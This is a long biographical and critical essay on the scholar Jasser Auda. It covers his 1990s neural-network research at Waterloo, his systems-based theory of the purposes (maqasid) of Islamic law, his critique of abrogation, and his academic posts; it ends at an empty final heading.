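# Jasser Auda: from systems engineering to Islamic legal theory and the Maqasid Institute

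## Education in Cairo and neural network research at Waterloo

Jasser Auda (born in Cairo in November 1966) is a Canadian scholar of Islamic law. He argues that jurists should treat that law as a system and judge its rulings by the purposes they serve. He came to the subject from engineering. He studied at Cairo University in the 1980s, emigrated to Canada in the early 1990s and completed a doctoral thesis on neural networks at the University of Waterloo, Ontario, in 1996. He earned a master's degree in Islamic law in 2004, was directing a research centre in London by 2005 and published his best-known book in 2007. He also took a second doctorate, in the philosophy of Islamic law, from the University of Wales. He later held posts in Doha and elsewhere, and at the end of 2015 he and Basma Abdelgafar planned the Maqasid Institute, a research and teaching body. Most of these facts come from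 Auda himself or from institutions that employed or published him. His engineering years are easier to check because technical papers survive from them.

### The law and its purposes

Sharia is the way of life that Muslims believe God has revealed, including its moral and legal norms. Muslims look for it in the Quran and in reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. Those texts leave many cases open, so jurists reason from them to particular rulings. *Fiqh* is the human understanding of Sharia that jurists have developed in this way over fourteen centuries. *Ijtihad* is a qualified jurist's reasoning towards a ruling, and a *fatwa* is a jurist's or council's answer to a question of Islamic law, which normally has no force in state law. *Usul al-fiqh*, or Islamic legal theory, is the study of the sources and methods of this reasoning, including questions such as how far an analogy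 may extend and whose agreement makes a consensus.

In *Maqasid al-Shariah as Philosophy of Islamic Law*, Auda (2007) uses these distinctions to criticize some fatwas without faulting Sharia or, in general, fiqh as the work of scholars for their own times. He argues that a jurist who copies an answer word for word from a classical book is quite possibly answering a question from a different world.

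As a remedy, he proposes attention to the *maqasid*, the purposes that Islamic law is held to serve. Some purposes explain single rulings: obligatory charity promotes social welfare, and the ban on alcohol protects the mind. Classical jurists also ranked purposes on three levels. "Necessities" are essential to human life and usually comprise faith, life, mind, offspring and wealth, though some jurists added honour. "Needs" are less essential, and "luxuries" make life more beautiful. The levels support one another, with needs protecting the necessities.

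Following a ruling usually serves its purpose. The classical example of a conflict between the two is a report about the Banu Qurayza, a tribe living near Medina. The Prophet sent a group of his companions there and told them to pray the afternoon prayer when they arrived. They were still on the road when the time for that prayer had almost run out. Some thought the instruction was plain and they must wait. Others thought the Prophet had only meant them to hurry, and that they should pray on the way. When the companions told him afterwards, he approved both opinions. Jurists concluded from this that both were permissible. Auda notes that only one leading jurist dissented. Ibn Hazm, a literalist, wrote that the whole group should have waited until they arrived, even if that meant praying after midnight.

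The report supports maqasid less than advocates might like. It allows a reader to follow the purpose of an instruction but doesn't require it, and the companions who kept to the letter fared just as well. It also concerns prayer, and later theory gives purposes the least room in matters of worship. Al-Shatibi, the fourteenth-century jurist who wrote what became the standard treatment of maqasid, made literal compliance the default in acts of worship and the consideration of purposes the default in worldly dealings. His rule had an early precedent in an answer given by Umar, the second caliph. Someone asked him why pilgrims still jogged around the Kaaba with their shoulders uncovered, since the Prophet had ordered it as a show of strength to the people of Mecca and Islam had long since prevailed there. Umar answered that Muslims would not give up what they had done in the Prophet's time.

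Umar behaved differently in worldly matters. During a famine in Medina, he suspended the scriptural punishment for theft. Auda reads this as a decision based on purpose, arguing that Umar thought justice more fundamental than the specific rule and that punishing people who lacked the means to survive would have been unjust. Traditionalist jurists instead explain the suspension through the classical theory of analogy, in which a jurist extends a ruling to a new case by identifying its operative cause (*illa*). This cause must be exact and must not vary with circumstances. Traditionalists define the cause of the punishment as theft by a person who is not in need. That cause is absent in a famine, so they conclude that the rule did not apply and Umar did not override it.

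Auda replies that being "in need" changes with circumstances, so it fails the jurists' own test of exactness and is in fact a purpose, not a cause. He seems right about the classification, but this settles less than it appears to, since both sides think Umar decided correctly. They disagree about cases where nobody can construct a suitable cause. In those cases, Auda says, traditionalists discount Umar's precedent as contrary to the texts, whereas he would base the ruling on the purpose.

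Jurists took centuries to turn such intuitions into a theory. Auda credits al-Hakim al-Tirmidhi with the first known book to have "maqasid" in its title, a study of the spiritual meaning of each movement in prayer. In a Cairo manuscript of about 400 pages that al-Qaffal finished in 969, Auda found reasons for rulings across the ordinary chapters of fiqh but no general theory of purposes. Al-Juwayni (died 1085) provided that theory. He sorted purposes by how necessary they were and named faith, souls, minds, private parts and money as the things the law protects. His student al-Ghazali (died 1111) put the list in the order faith, life, mind, offspring, wealth, and coined the term "preservation" for the law's protection of them. He also held that when two necessities conflict, the higher one takes priority.

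Al-Ghazali did not fully follow his own theory. He belonged to the Shafi'i school, which accepted analogy as the only valid form of ijtihad, and he refused to base a ruling on purposes alone. Yet he treated a purpose as a cause when he argued that solid intoxicants are forbidden, like wine, because the ban on wine preserves people's minds.

Al-Shatibi (died 1388) went furthest, moving purposes into the foundations of the law. Earlier writers had placed them under "unrestricted interests", a heading for matters on which the texts are silent. He held that no particular ruling could override the universal principles of necessities, needs and luxuries. This reversed the usual order even in his own Maliki school, where specific evidence took precedence over general evidence. He also made knowledge of the purposes a condition of sound ijtihad. He argued that inferring purposes from so many texts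 makes them certain, answering the possible objection that they are only probable because the texts seldom state them. His book remained the standard text on maqasid until the twentieth century, but Auda, whose own project revives the proposal to make purposes foundational, concedes that this proposal won less acceptance.

This history is Auda's own account, and he has a stake in it. For instance, he reads al-Juwayni's political treatise *Ghiyath al-Umam* as a plan to rebuild Islamic law on its purposes that al-Juwayni disguised to avoid persecution. He admits this reading needs more research.

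### Cairo

In *Maqasid as a Strategic Project for the Muslim Ummah*, Auda recalls that in the 1980s he learned traditional Islamic subjects in the study circles of al-Azhar Mosque, the old centre of religious learning in Cairo, while taking what he calls "secular sciences" at Cairo University. He felt a gap between the two and was looking for an intellectual project that could close it. In the acknowledgements of his 2007 book, he names three early teachers of Islamic law and the Quran: Mohammad al-Ghazaly, Ismail Sadiq al-Adawi and Mahmoud Faraj.

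Auda found an answer in a lecture by al-Ghazaly (died 1996, and unconnected with the medieval al-Ghazali's school of theory) on the "Islamization of Knowledge". This was the programme of the International Institute of Islamic Thought (IIIT), a research body founded in 1981 and based in Virginia. Al-Ghazaly told his audience that the name did not imply hostility to modern science. He said that some philosophers, scientists and historians had made mistakes about human beings, life and history, especially the history of Islam, and that Muslims should correct those mistakes from the Quran and build on everything else that modern scholarship had achieved. This view allowed an engineering student to continue in his field. Auda sought out the institute and began to study with scholars who wrote and lectured for it, including Taha al-Alwani and Yusuf al-Qaradawi.

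There is no reason to doubt the outline, but Auda wrote it decades later, in a tribute to Jamal Barzinji, the IIIT president who died in 2015. In the same essay he presents his work on maqasid as a continuation of the Islamization project. Such tributes tend to make the path from student to scholar look direct, and Auda's may have been less direct at the time.

Auda almost certainly studied communications engineering at Cairo University. IIUM's *Staff Directory*, from the International Islamic University Malaysia, where he is a visiting professor, lists a bachelor's and a master's degree of science from Cairo, both in "Communication", which in English could also mean media studies. A paper he co-wrote supports the engineering reading. In *A new composite feature vector for Arabic handwritten signature recognition*, Darwish and Auda (1994) compared 210 ways of turning a scanned signature into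 numbers that a computer could classify. They put together a compact set of these measurements and reached a recognition rate of 98.6 per cent. The conference record places the paper in Cairo University's Department of Computer Engineering, but it gives only one affiliation for the two authors, so it does not prove which department awarded Auda's degrees.

### From Cairo to Waterloo

Auda moved to Canada in the early 1990s and, by his own account, became active in the leadership of the Muslim Students Association of the United States and Canada. He published his technical papers from these years as "Gasser Auda", a spelling that reflects the Egyptian pronunciation of his first name with a hard *g*.

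Jasser Auda's 2007 book shows that he and Gasser Auda are the same person. Its bibliography lists a book on maqasid, his 2004 master's dissertation in Islamic law and a Waterloo doctoral thesis, "Cooperative Modular Neural Network Classifiers", under "Auda, Gasser". In the acknowledgements, he thanks Mohamed Kamel and "Hazem Rafat" for ideas he developed from his doctoral studies at Waterloo. Mohamed Kamel and Hazem Raafat co-wrote Gasser Auda's papers.

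The thesis dates from 1996 and comes from Waterloo's Department of Systems Design Engineering. Kamel and Raafat probably supervised it, though Auda does not quite say so in his acknowledgements. There he uses the word "supervision" for Gary Bunt, who oversaw his doctorate in Wales. An earlier paper by Auda, Kamel and Raafat, from June 1994, lists the address of the University of Regina in Saskatchewan. Since the record again lists one address for all the authors, it may be Raafat's or Kamel's and need not mean that Auda studied there.

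### The cooperative modular neural network

The research concerned classification, the task of using measurements of an object to decide which of several classes it belongs to. A neural network passes the measurements through layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights and produces one number for each class. The class with the highest number is the network's output. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on labelled examples. The standard method is backpropagation, which traces the error at the output back to the weights that contributed to it.

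A single neural network performs poorly as the number of classes grows, because all the classes share the same weights and an adjustment that separates two similar classes can blur the boundary between two others. Auda, Kamel and Raafat (1996), in *Modular neural network architectures for classification*, described the modular alternative as a "divide and conquer" approach that splits the task among several small networks and combines their outputs. They identified the division of the task and the joint decision as the two points where such a design can fail.

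Auda, Kamel and Raafat had proposed their own answer two years earlier, in *A new neural network structure with cooperative modules* (1994). In their design, a network first sorts the data without using labels. This divides the problem into simpler parts, so that classes that lie close together, and therefore overlap, can go to the same module. Each module is a small network that learns one part. The new element was that every module also learns some extra classes, each representing a whole group that belongs to another module. A module can therefore signal that an object is outside its competence and indicate which module should handle it. These signals are the "votes". The design averages the votes for each module and multiplies the average by that module's class outputs. Its designers reported that it was more accurate than a single network trained by backpropagation and learned faster.

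The following example, with made-up numbers, shows the mechanism. Suppose there are six classes and three modules, and the object's true class is 3.

| Module | Outputs for its own classes | Vote for A | Vote for B | Vote for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | class 1: 0.30; class 2: 0.10 | – | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| B | class 3: 0.60; class 4: 0.30 | 0.3 | – | 0.1 |
| C | class 5: 0.05; class 6: 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.6 | – |

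The votes for B add up to 1.3, against 0.8 for A and 0.3 for C, so module B's output is used. That output is class 3, which is correct.

If B's vote for A rises from 0.3 to 0.9, as it might if B badly misjudged the object, A's total becomes 1.4 and A makes the decision, picking class 1. A different voting rule would have prevented this mistake. If each module votes only for its top choice among the others, B still wins by two votes to one. The 1994 method of multiplying also avoids the mistake, since A's average vote of 0.7 times 0.30 gives 0.21 for class 1, while B's 0.65 times 0.60 gives 0.39 for class 3.

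Choosing a rule was thus a real part of the research. Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel (2003), in *A Probabilistic Model for the Cooperative Modular Neural Network*, list four that Auda and his co-authors had proposed for the network:

- Plurality: each module votes for one other module, and the module with the most votes decides.
- Borda count: each module ranks the others, and the ranks earn points.
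- Fuzzy vote: the votes are numbers, and the largest sum wins.
- Nash vote: the votes are multiplied together, so a single vote near zero can sink a candidate.

### What the tests found

Auda and Kamel presented the full design in the journal *Pattern Recognition Letters* in 1997. One of their tests used artificial data with 20 classes of points on a plane, each scattered around a randomly placed centre, so that some classes were separate and others overlapped. Wanas, Kamel and colleagues, including Auda, used the same problem with 100 points per class in *Feature-based decision aggregation in modular neural network classifiers* (1999). Their best single network classified 72.3 per cent of the test points correctly, and a majority vote among six networks reached 79.9 per cent. A newer design, in which a further network learned how much weight to give each of the six, reached 82 per cent.

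The second problem in that paper was closer to Auda's work in Cairo. Five people wrote out the 28 letters of the Arabic alphabet ten times each, and the researchers reduced each letter to 46 measurements. The best single network recognised 90.3 per cent of the letters and the newer design 95 per cent. Wanas and colleagues add that the newer design beat the methods in the 1997 paper on the same task, so the Waterloo group had improved on the results of Auda's cooperative network within two years.

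In 1998 Auda and Kamel compared ten modular classifiers on two benchmark problems to help users choose a design that suited their task and computing resources. The designs ranged from ensembles, which combine the answers of several networks by majority vote or averaging, to hierarchical ones. Auda and Kamel included their own cooperative network, which is normal in engineering but makes later tests by other people more informative.

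Alexandre and colleagues ran such a test, although Kamel was one of them. They gave the cooperative network and an ordinary single network the same number of weights, so any difference had to come from how the weights were connected. On an artificial problem with 17 classes in five clusters, the cooperative network had an error rate of 14.55 per cent and the single network 17.61 per cent. The results varied by about three percentage points between repetitions, roughly as much as the gap between the networks. The researchers also calculated that the cooperative network's error rate would have fallen only to 13.80 per cent if the voting had always chosen the right module, so most of the errors came from the specialist modules and few from the voting.

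The single network did better, however, on a simpler task, telling apart four vowels recorded from 76 speakers. Its error rate was 6.41 per cent, against 8.39 for the cooperative network. Alexandre and colleagues suspected that the problem was too easy to be worth dividing, because the cooperative network used some of its weights for voting while the single network could use them all for the vowels. They advised using a simple architecture for a simple problem. All of these networks were tiny, with a few dozen units each, and the figures are of historical interest only.

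Auda later described this doctorate as "background education" and not a career, though he was still publishing from Waterloo in 1999 and later taught there. Biographies usually give its subject as systems analysis. The cover of Auda's *Maqasid al-Shariah as Philosophy of Islamic Law* has "Systems Analysis and Design", which is close to the department's name but barely describes the thesis. He has said the degree informed his systems approach to Islamic law. The connection is looser than the shared word "systems" suggests, since the papers are about dividing a classification task and pooling votes, while the book on law uses concepts from general systems theory such as wholeness, openness and purposefulness.

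## The second doctorate and the systems approach to Islamic law

Auda took his first degrees in Islamic law from an American institution, though his biographies disagree about which one. CILE's *Dr. Jasser Auda*, a profile from the Research Center for Islamic Legislation and Ethics in Doha, says he wrote his master's thesis on maqasid at the Islamic American University. IIUM's directory in Malaysia lists "American University, Washington", a different and much better-known institution. Auda confirms the first account in his 2007 book, where he thanks Ahmad al-Assaal and Salah Soltan for encouraging him to study maqasid at the Islamic American University in Michigan. The directory probably omitted the word "Islamic", and it seems to have done the same for his bachelor's degree in Islamic studies.

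At the end of 2004 he published a nine-page research note in a Malaysian journal, still under the name Gasser Auda. It criticized abrogation (*naskh*), the replacement of one ruling by a later one, which allows a jurist who finds two texts in conflict to treat the earlier one as cancelled. Auda (2004), in *"Abrogation of Rulings" Methodology*, argued that most claims of abrogation date from after the Prophet's lifetime, when scholars needed to explain texts that looked contradictory to them. He wanted jurists to put each text back in its context and apply it according to its purpose. The abstract in his own copy, *A Critique of Abrogation of Rulings* (2004), is different and adds that the rulings Islam did abolish were pre-Islamic customs. He later expanded the argument into a book, published in English as *A Critique of the Theory of Abrogation* (2019).

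By 2005 he was living in London as founding director of the Al-Maqasid Research Centre in the Philosophy of Islamic Law. The centre was part of the Al-Furqan Islamic Heritage Foundation, which the former Saudi oil minister Ahmed Zaki Yamani had founded in 1988 to preserve and publish manuscripts. Yamani chaired the centre and appointed Auda as director. Auda dates his first book, *Fiqh al-Maqasid*, to 2005. IIIT published it in Arabic, with a subtitle that translates as "Basing Islamic Rulings on their Purposes". He was also close to finishing a doctorate at the University of Wales, Lampeter.

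Jamal Barzinji of IIIT visited London that year, and Auda sent him the draft of a second book and asked for a meeting. As Auda tells it, Barzinji heard his presentation and replied, "This is not a book. It is an intellectual project." Auda explained that he wanted to restructure the current understanding of Islam around its purposes, starting with legal theory and then other disciplines. Barzinji, who had an engineering doctorate himself, asked about his training. Auda replied that his own engineering doctorate was a background education, but that it had informed the systems approach of his research in Wales. If the Welsh research already used that approach, the thesis and the book must overlap a good deal.

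### Law as a system

Auda finished the introduction to *Maqasid al-Shariah as Philosophy of Islamic Law* in July 2007. (The book's copyright date is 2007, though he and library catalogues later date it to 2008.) That morning he had driven to his office through London, which was on its highest terrorism alert, angry that people were committing crimes in the name of Islamic law. He saw the problem as one of method, in that jurists too often take a single text, read it literally and force the answer into one of two categories, such as obligatory or forbidden.

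His remedy is to treat usul al-fiqh as a system, a set of interacting parts that form a whole and perform some function. This system takes scripture and the facts of life as inputs and produces rulings. He surveyed the general systems theories then available and found most too closely tied to machines, organisms or business firms, so he drew up six features of his own.

**Cognitive nature** is the idea that a jurist constructs the law (fiqh) in his or her mind while reflecting on revelation. Ibn Taymiyya, a fourteenth-century jurist, had already used the phrase "in the mind of the jurist". This idea takes fiqh out of revealed knowledge, where traditional accounts had placed it beside the Quran. A juristic opinion therefore cannot be an article of faith, and rejecting one does not make anyone a heretic. Auda sides with the Validators, a medieval group who held that contradictory rulings by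 qualified jurists can all be correct. He also divides the Prophet's words and acts into three kinds: those that convey the divine message, those that belong to a specific role such as judge or military leader, and everyday human decisions with no legal force.

Auda uses **wholeness** to mean that a jurist should derive rulings from the body of texts as a whole. Fakhr al-Din al-Razi (died 1209) had listed nine reasons why a single text yields only probability. For example, its wording might be metaphorical, or its scope might be limited in ways no one recorded. Auda accepts these reasons and adds three, but he thinks al-Razi missed the larger problem that a single text is partial even when its meaning is certain.

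**Openness** is a system's exchange with its surroundings. Classical theory allowed for it through analogy, public interest and custom, but Auda finds that custom governed little more than dowries, currencies and headgear. He would extend custom to include the jurist's whole worldview and require that worldview to be scientifically sound. For example, a jurist who needs to know how long a pregnancy can last should ask doctors. His example of a closed worldview is again Ibn Taymiyya, who held that Arabs were better than other peoples and therefore disapproved of non-Arabs leading them in prayer.

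**Interrelated hierarchy** concerns classification. Textbooks sort the schools of law by whether each accepts a given source. Auda prefers to sort by concepts, which allow several criteria at once and blurred edges. He then studies how the groups connect. Purposes also have levels. Some apply to the whole law, some to one branch (the welfare of children in family law), and some explain a single ruling, such as the permission for a sick person to break a fast.

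**Multidimensionality** covers both the number of dimensions a jurist considers and the number of levels on each. Auda's main example of levels is certainty. Traditional theory divides evidence into certain and uncertain, whereas he wants a continuous scale on which certainty rises with the number of supporting texts.

The scale is an improvement, but the number of texts is a poor guide by itself, because several texts may come from one narrator. Suppose a reader starts at even odds on whether the Prophet gave an instruction, and that each report of it is twice as likely to exist if he did. Three independent reports raise the odds to eight to one, or 89 per cent. If all three go back to the same narrator, the odds rise only to two to one, or 67 per cent. Hadith scholars, who study the chains of narrators who passed down the Prophet's words, have long paid attention to this difference.

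**Purposefulness** governs the other features. Auda borrows a distinction from the systems theorists Russell Ackoff and Jamshid Gharajedaghi. A goal-seeking system mechanically reaches the same result by the same means under the same conditions, while a purposeful system can vary its means, and even its results, under the same conditions as long as they serve its purpose. Applied to law, this lets a ruling change while its purpose stays fixed. Jurists traditionally derive rulings from what a text states or implies linguistically. Auda adds "the implication of the purpose", whose priority depends on how important the purpose is. He also judges whether any method of ijtihad is valid by whether it realises the purposes of the law.

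### From protection to development

The content of the purposes therefore matters a great deal, and Auda thinks the classical list is out of date. It came from books of fiqh instead of scripture, concentrated on individuals, and left out justice and freedom. Its language was also defensive. The tenth-century philosopher al-Amiri had organised the purposes around punishments, and al-Juwayni and al-Ghazali then turned these into things to protect or preserve.

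Auda describes how twentieth-century writers gave protection a more active meaning. Preserving offspring became care for the family. Preserving the mind, once mainly a reason to ban alcohol, came to include scientific thinking and preventing a brain drain. Preserving wealth came to mean developing the economy and narrowing the gap between rich and poor, and preserving honour became preserving human dignity and, for some, human rights.

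Auda himself proposes making human development a purpose in its own right. He regards it as the main form of public interest today and would measure progress with the United Nations' Human Development Index. This gives the theory a way to check whether a purpose is being met, which it had lacked. He also hopes that people in Muslim countries will trust development targets more if the targets have a basis in Islamic law and no longer look like tools of Western domination.

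Auda wrongly says, though, that the index draws on more than 200 measures, including political participation and gender equality. The UN's reports published many such figures, but the index combined only life expectancy, education and income, so a rich monarchy could score well without letting anyone vote. Auda complains about oil states whose record on women's participation lags far behind their incomes, so he would need other measures as well.

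### The Verse of the Sword

Auda's best illustration of the problem with abrogation is verse 9:5 of the Quran, which tells Muslims, once the sacred months have passed, to "slay the pagans wherever you find them". Another verse, 2:256, says that there is no compulsion in religion.

A jurist who relies on abrogation places both verses on a single scale from war to peace, where they appear to exclude each other, and then asks which came later. Verse 9:5 dates from the ninth year after the Prophet's move to Medina, near the end of his life, so the earlier verse loses its legal force. According to Auda, most commentators reasoned this way and concluded that more than 200 verses on dialogue, patience and forgiveness were abrogated. Some also treated the Prophet's covenant with the Jews of Medina as cancelled, although it had described Muslims and Jews as one nation with two religions. This reasoning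 turned a command from a particular war into the permanent rule for dealing with non-Muslims.

Auda first places the verse in its historical context, which he takes to be a war between the Muslims and the pagans of Mecca. Mecca had surrendered the year before, but the surrounding verses support his general point. Verse 9:4 exempts pagans who have kept their treaties, and verse 9:6 requires Muslims to protect any pagan who asks for asylum. Auda then adds purpose as a second dimension and asks whether two texts that conflict on the first dimension could both serve the same purpose. If they can, both remain in force, one for conditions like those of that war and the other for peace.

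Auda doesn't name the purpose that these two verses share. It could reasonably be the community's safety to practise its faith. But reading the verses in context removes the conflict before any shared purpose is needed, and reading texts in context is the old method of conciliation, which every major school except the Hanafi ranks first in theory. Auda has a stronger argument when he charges that the schools seldom use this method. He quotes al-Karkhi, a tenth-century Hanafi, for the rule that any verse at odds with his school's opinion must be either out of context or abrogated.

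The purpose matters more in a case about child custody. The Prophet told a divorced woman that she had first claim to her son unless she remarried. Yet Umm Salama kept her children when she married the Prophet himself. Most schools dropped the second report as less authentic and gave custody to the father whenever a mother remarried, while Ibn Hazm dropped the first. Auda keeps both by asking what was best for the children in each case, and he cites al-San'ani, an eighteenth-century Yemeni jurist, who would award custody to the more capable parent. That rule is attractive, but Auda passes over the fact that Umm Salama was a widow, so her children had no living father to claim them. A traditional jurist could therefore reconcile the two reports and keep the rule against remarried mothers.

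Auda also tried to show that abrogation has no basis in the Prophet's own words. He searched 16 hadith collections for the Arabic root *n-s-kh* and found about 40 uses, all in narrators' comments. This is useful evidence about the term, but it is weaker evidence about the idea, because in a well-known hadith the Prophet changes a ruling without using the word, saying that he used to forbid visits to graves and now permits them. The root also occurs in Quran 2:106, the traditional proof text for abrogation, though Auda regards the verse's meaning as open to dispute.

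### Objections to the argument

Some specialists admired the book. *Ijtihad in the Light of the Goals of Sharia*, a study of Auda's theory, treats his work as an important milestone. Abdallah Bin Bayyah, a leading authority on usul al-fiqh, called it "courageous research" in a cover endorsement and noted Auda's ambition to develop new procedures of ijtihad. *The Objectives of Maqaṣid al-Shariʻah*, a journal review of his short *Beginner's Guide*, counts maqasid among the "cutting-edge" areas of traditional Islamic research. The traditionalist and literalist positions that Auda argues against, along with some of his own admissions, are more useful than this praise for testing his argument.

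Auda's argument assumes that God had purposes in revealing the law. The Ash'aris, one of the main Sunni schools of theology, objected that whoever acts for a purpose needs something, and God needs nothing. Their Mu'tazili opponents thought that purposeless action would be meaningless and so unworthy of God. Auda prefers the Maturidi answer, that God acts for purposes out of grace, to meet human needs rather than his own. That answer is enough for a legal theory. Auda also points out that several officially Ash'ari jurists, including al-Shatibi, reasoned about purposes anyway.

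It is harder to say who decides what the purposes are. Modern scholars have drawn different lists from the Quran. Rashid Rida found reform, reason and women's rights, while Taha al-Alwani found the oneness of God, purification of the soul and the development of civilisation. Auda admits that such lists reflect each scholar's own view of what needs reforming. Scholars can also interpret the same purpose very differently. Classical writers used the "preservation of religion" to explain the punishment for apostasy, but some modern ones, including Ibn Ashur, take it to mean freedom of belief.

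Auda replies that every list of purposes, including his own, is a human construction and that several can be valid at once. This is consistent with the cognitive nature of law but creates a difficulty for purposefulness, because a jurist cannot simply use purposes to judge whether rulings are valid if the purposes are just as fallible. Auda's scale of certainty partly addresses this by giving more weight to a purpose that appears in many independent texts, such as justice, than to one that a single reformer has inferred from a few. Even so, jurists who agree on justice can disagree about what it requires of an inheritance law, and the theory has no procedure for settling that disagreement.

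Traditionalists worry most that purposes will override explicit texts. Auda's best precedent for answering them is Umar's refusal to divide the conquered lands of Egypt and Iraq among his soldiers. The soldiers could cite specific verses on the spoils of war. Umar answered with another verse, which states the purpose of keeping wealth from circulating only among the rich, so he was weighing one Quranic text against another.

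Horses are a more difficult case. The Prophet exempted them from *zakat*, the obligatory charity, but Umar included them once they became more valuable than camels. Of the known schools, only the Hanafi accepts such an extension. Ibn Hazm held that zakat applies to only eight kinds of property. Yusuf al-Qaradawi replied that God was unlikely to burden the owner of five camels and spare a businessman who earns in a day what a shepherd earns in years. Auda agrees, and would say that Umar followed the Prophet's intention. He may be right, but here the purpose does override the plain wording.

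The main safeguard against purposes overriding texts is the rule that jurists follow the letter in matters of worship. Auda accepts this rule for prayer, fasting and pilgrimage, but he thinks jurists have made the category too large. For example, they class the charity due at the end of Ramadan as worship, so many still require people to pay it in the foodstuffs of seventh-century Arabia, even where dates and barley are no use to the poor. The example is persuasive, but it also shows that Auda wants to use purposes to narrow the rule that protects texts from them.

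The systems theory is the least secure part of Auda's argument because it organises his case for reform without giving an independent reason to accept it. He finds an Islamic precedent for most of its features: Ibn Taymiyya and the Validators for cognitive nature, al-Shatibi for wholeness and purposefulness, and conciliation for multidimensionality. But he says these remained isolated insights. Al-Juwayni and al-Shatibi praised holistic evidence, while jurists went on reasoning from one cause to one ruling. The six features make a real contribution as a checklist for finding that habit across many schools, but Auda chose them to suit the task. For example, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela held that living systems renew themselves by activity directed inwards. Auda kept the idea of self-renewal but attributed it to contact with the outside world. Someone who wanted a more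 closed legal system could have kept the original version.

Auda continued to use the vocabulary of systems thinking after he turned to a method based directly on the Quran. IIUM's *Prof. Dr. Jasser Auda* lists a 2025 article on maqasid-based legal reform with the subtitle "systemic thinking for social transformation".

Auda acknowledges a debt to his professors at Waterloo but doesn't say which ideas he owes to them. His discussion of classification uses terms familiar in pattern recognition, such as "feature space", but he attributes that material to cognitive science. In the most suggestive passage, he recalls having "previously proposed" that efficient systems need five things: goal-orientation, openness, cooperation between subsystems, hierarchy, and a balance between decomposition and integration. He adds that cooperation helps a system use all the information inside it, which is a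 fair description of what the votes did in his neural networks. Openness, hierarchy and a version of goal-orientation reappear among the six features of Islamic law, but he leaves out cooperation and the balance between decomposition and integration, the two closest to the networks he had built.

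## University posts, the Doha centre and scholarly councils

By January 2012 Auda was deputy director of a new research centre on Islamic ethics in Doha. That job is easy to document because Qatar Foundation, which ran the centre, issued press releases about it. His university posts are harder to document because most appear only in short biographies that seldom give a date or a subject and are probably based on notes he supplied.

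### University posts

The clearest record is of Auda's post at Carleton University in Ottawa. The university announced in *The Carleton Centre for the Study of Islam's First Visiting Scholar* that he would be at the centre for the academic year 2015–16. A visiting scholar is normally a guest who lectures or does research for a fixed period. IIIT's *Scholars' Biographies* (2014) gives him the higher rank of visiting professor at Carleton, in an entry that IIIT must have updated after 2014. islamicknowledge.ca's *Professor Jasser Auda* includes Carleton among the universities where he "worked as a professor". In these biographies, "professor" may mean only that he taught or lectured somewhere.

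| Institution | Post | Dates | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Waterloo | Professor | Not given | CILE, IIIT |
| Ryerson University, now Toronto Metropolitan University | Professor | Not given | islamicknowledge.ca; Carleton University has only "taught" |
| Alexandria University, Faculty of Law | Professor | Not given | CILE, IIIT |
| American University of Sharjah | Professor | Not given | CILE; Carleton University has only "taught" |
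| Qatar Faculty of Islamic Studies | Professor, teaching maqasid | In post in 2012 | CILE, Auda |
| Carleton University | Visiting scholar | 2015–16 | Carleton University |
| University of Brunei Darussalam | Professor | Not given | islamicknowledge.ca |
| International Islamic University Malaysia | Visiting professor, then professor fellow | Fellow in 2026 | IIUM |

Biographical notes are the only evidence for the Waterloo, Ryerson, Alexandria, Sharjah and Brunei posts, and for a visiting professorship at Loyola University Chicago's law school, which appears in a course biography from the Muslim Association of Canada. The order in which posts appear in successive biographies gives a rough chronology. CILE's profile, from his time in Doha, lists Alexandria and Sharjah, so he taught there before he left Qatar. Brunei is missing from that profile and from the later Carleton and IIIT lists,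 so that post probably came after Carleton.

His subject at Waterloo was probably engineering, the field of his 1999 paper with Wanas and colleagues, which lists a Waterloo e-mail address for him. In Malaysia he belongs to the International Institute of Islamic Thought and Civilisation, which is part of the university and easily confused with IIIT in Virginia. IIUM calls him "Professor of Islamic Law and Maqasid Studies" and a "Professor Fellow", a title that does not necessarily mean a permanent salaried chair. The Doha professorship looks most like an ordinary academic job, because he taught students and supervised their research.

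At Carleton he planned four public lectures under the title *Examining Shariah: From Islamic Law to Islamic Ethics*. The first distinguished Sharia and fiqh from *qanun*, the law of the state, and *urf*, or custom. The second contrasted his reading of the Quran's view of women with Muslim practice. The fourth was about the identity of Canadian Muslims.

The third lecture was about the "land of Islam", a term classical jurists used for territory under Muslim rule or law. Auda wanted to tie the idea of Islamic authority to justice, mercy and the common good, which would challenge current notions of an Islamic state. He gave the lecture in late March 2016, days after the Brussels bombings, and by then it also covered counter-terrorism. In a note on his website, he recalls a discussion of "ghettoes in Canada" and of a definition of terrorism that would include governments as well as individuals.

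### The centre in Doha

Qatar Foundation, a state-backed education and research organisation chaired by Sheikha Moza bint Nasser, launched the Research Center for Islamic Legislation and Ethics (CILE) on 15 January 2012. The centre was part of the Qatar Faculty of Islamic Studies, where Auda taught. Qatar Foundation (2012) called it the first centre in the world to focus on Islamic legislation and ethical thought. That claim is doubtful unless it refers to the two subjects combined, because Auda's centre in London had been working on the philosophy of Islamic law since 2005.

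Sheikha Moza told the launch conference that the centre should present Islamic principles in a way that would dispel misinterpretations and stereotypes. The centre was to bring together "scholars of the text" (jurists) and "scholars of the context" (doctors, economists and other specialists). This approach fits Auda's 2007 argument that jurists should keep their view of the world scientifically sound, but the formula came from the centre's director, Tariq Ramadan, who had argued in *Radical Reform* (2009) that experts in the sciences should share authority over Islamic ethics with experts in scripture. At the launch, Ramadan promised "concrete contributions and practical applications" as well as theory, as Gulf Times reported in *Research centre to focus on Islamic ethics*. CILE's *Research Center for Islamic Legislation and Ethics* still describes the centre's emphasis as applied ethics.

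In the surviving records, Auda appears mostly as the centre's public representative. In November 2012 he demonstrated its new website to an audience in Doha, according to Qatar Foundation's *New website unveiled by Research Center for Islamic Legislation and Ethics* (2012). He also attended a three-day seminar on bioethics that ended on 7 January 2013. Qatar Foundation (2013) reported that the participants discussed how to derive Islamic principles of bioethics from maqasid, and whether the four principles common in Western bioethics (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice) are universal. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp, who had formulated those four principles with James Childress, also took part.

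The two approaches can lead to different medical decisions. Suppose a competent adult refuses a transfusion that would save her life. Autonomy supports her refusal, while doing good supports the transfusion. Beauchamp and Childress do not rank their principles, so the doctor has to weigh them in each case. Al-Ghazali's ranked list puts life above everything but faith and omits autonomy, so a jurist who used it alone would struggle to defend the refusal. Adding freedom, which Auda thinks the list lacks, would give the jurist grounds to defend it, but would also require the weighing that a ranked list was supposed to avoid.

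### The Egyptian argument

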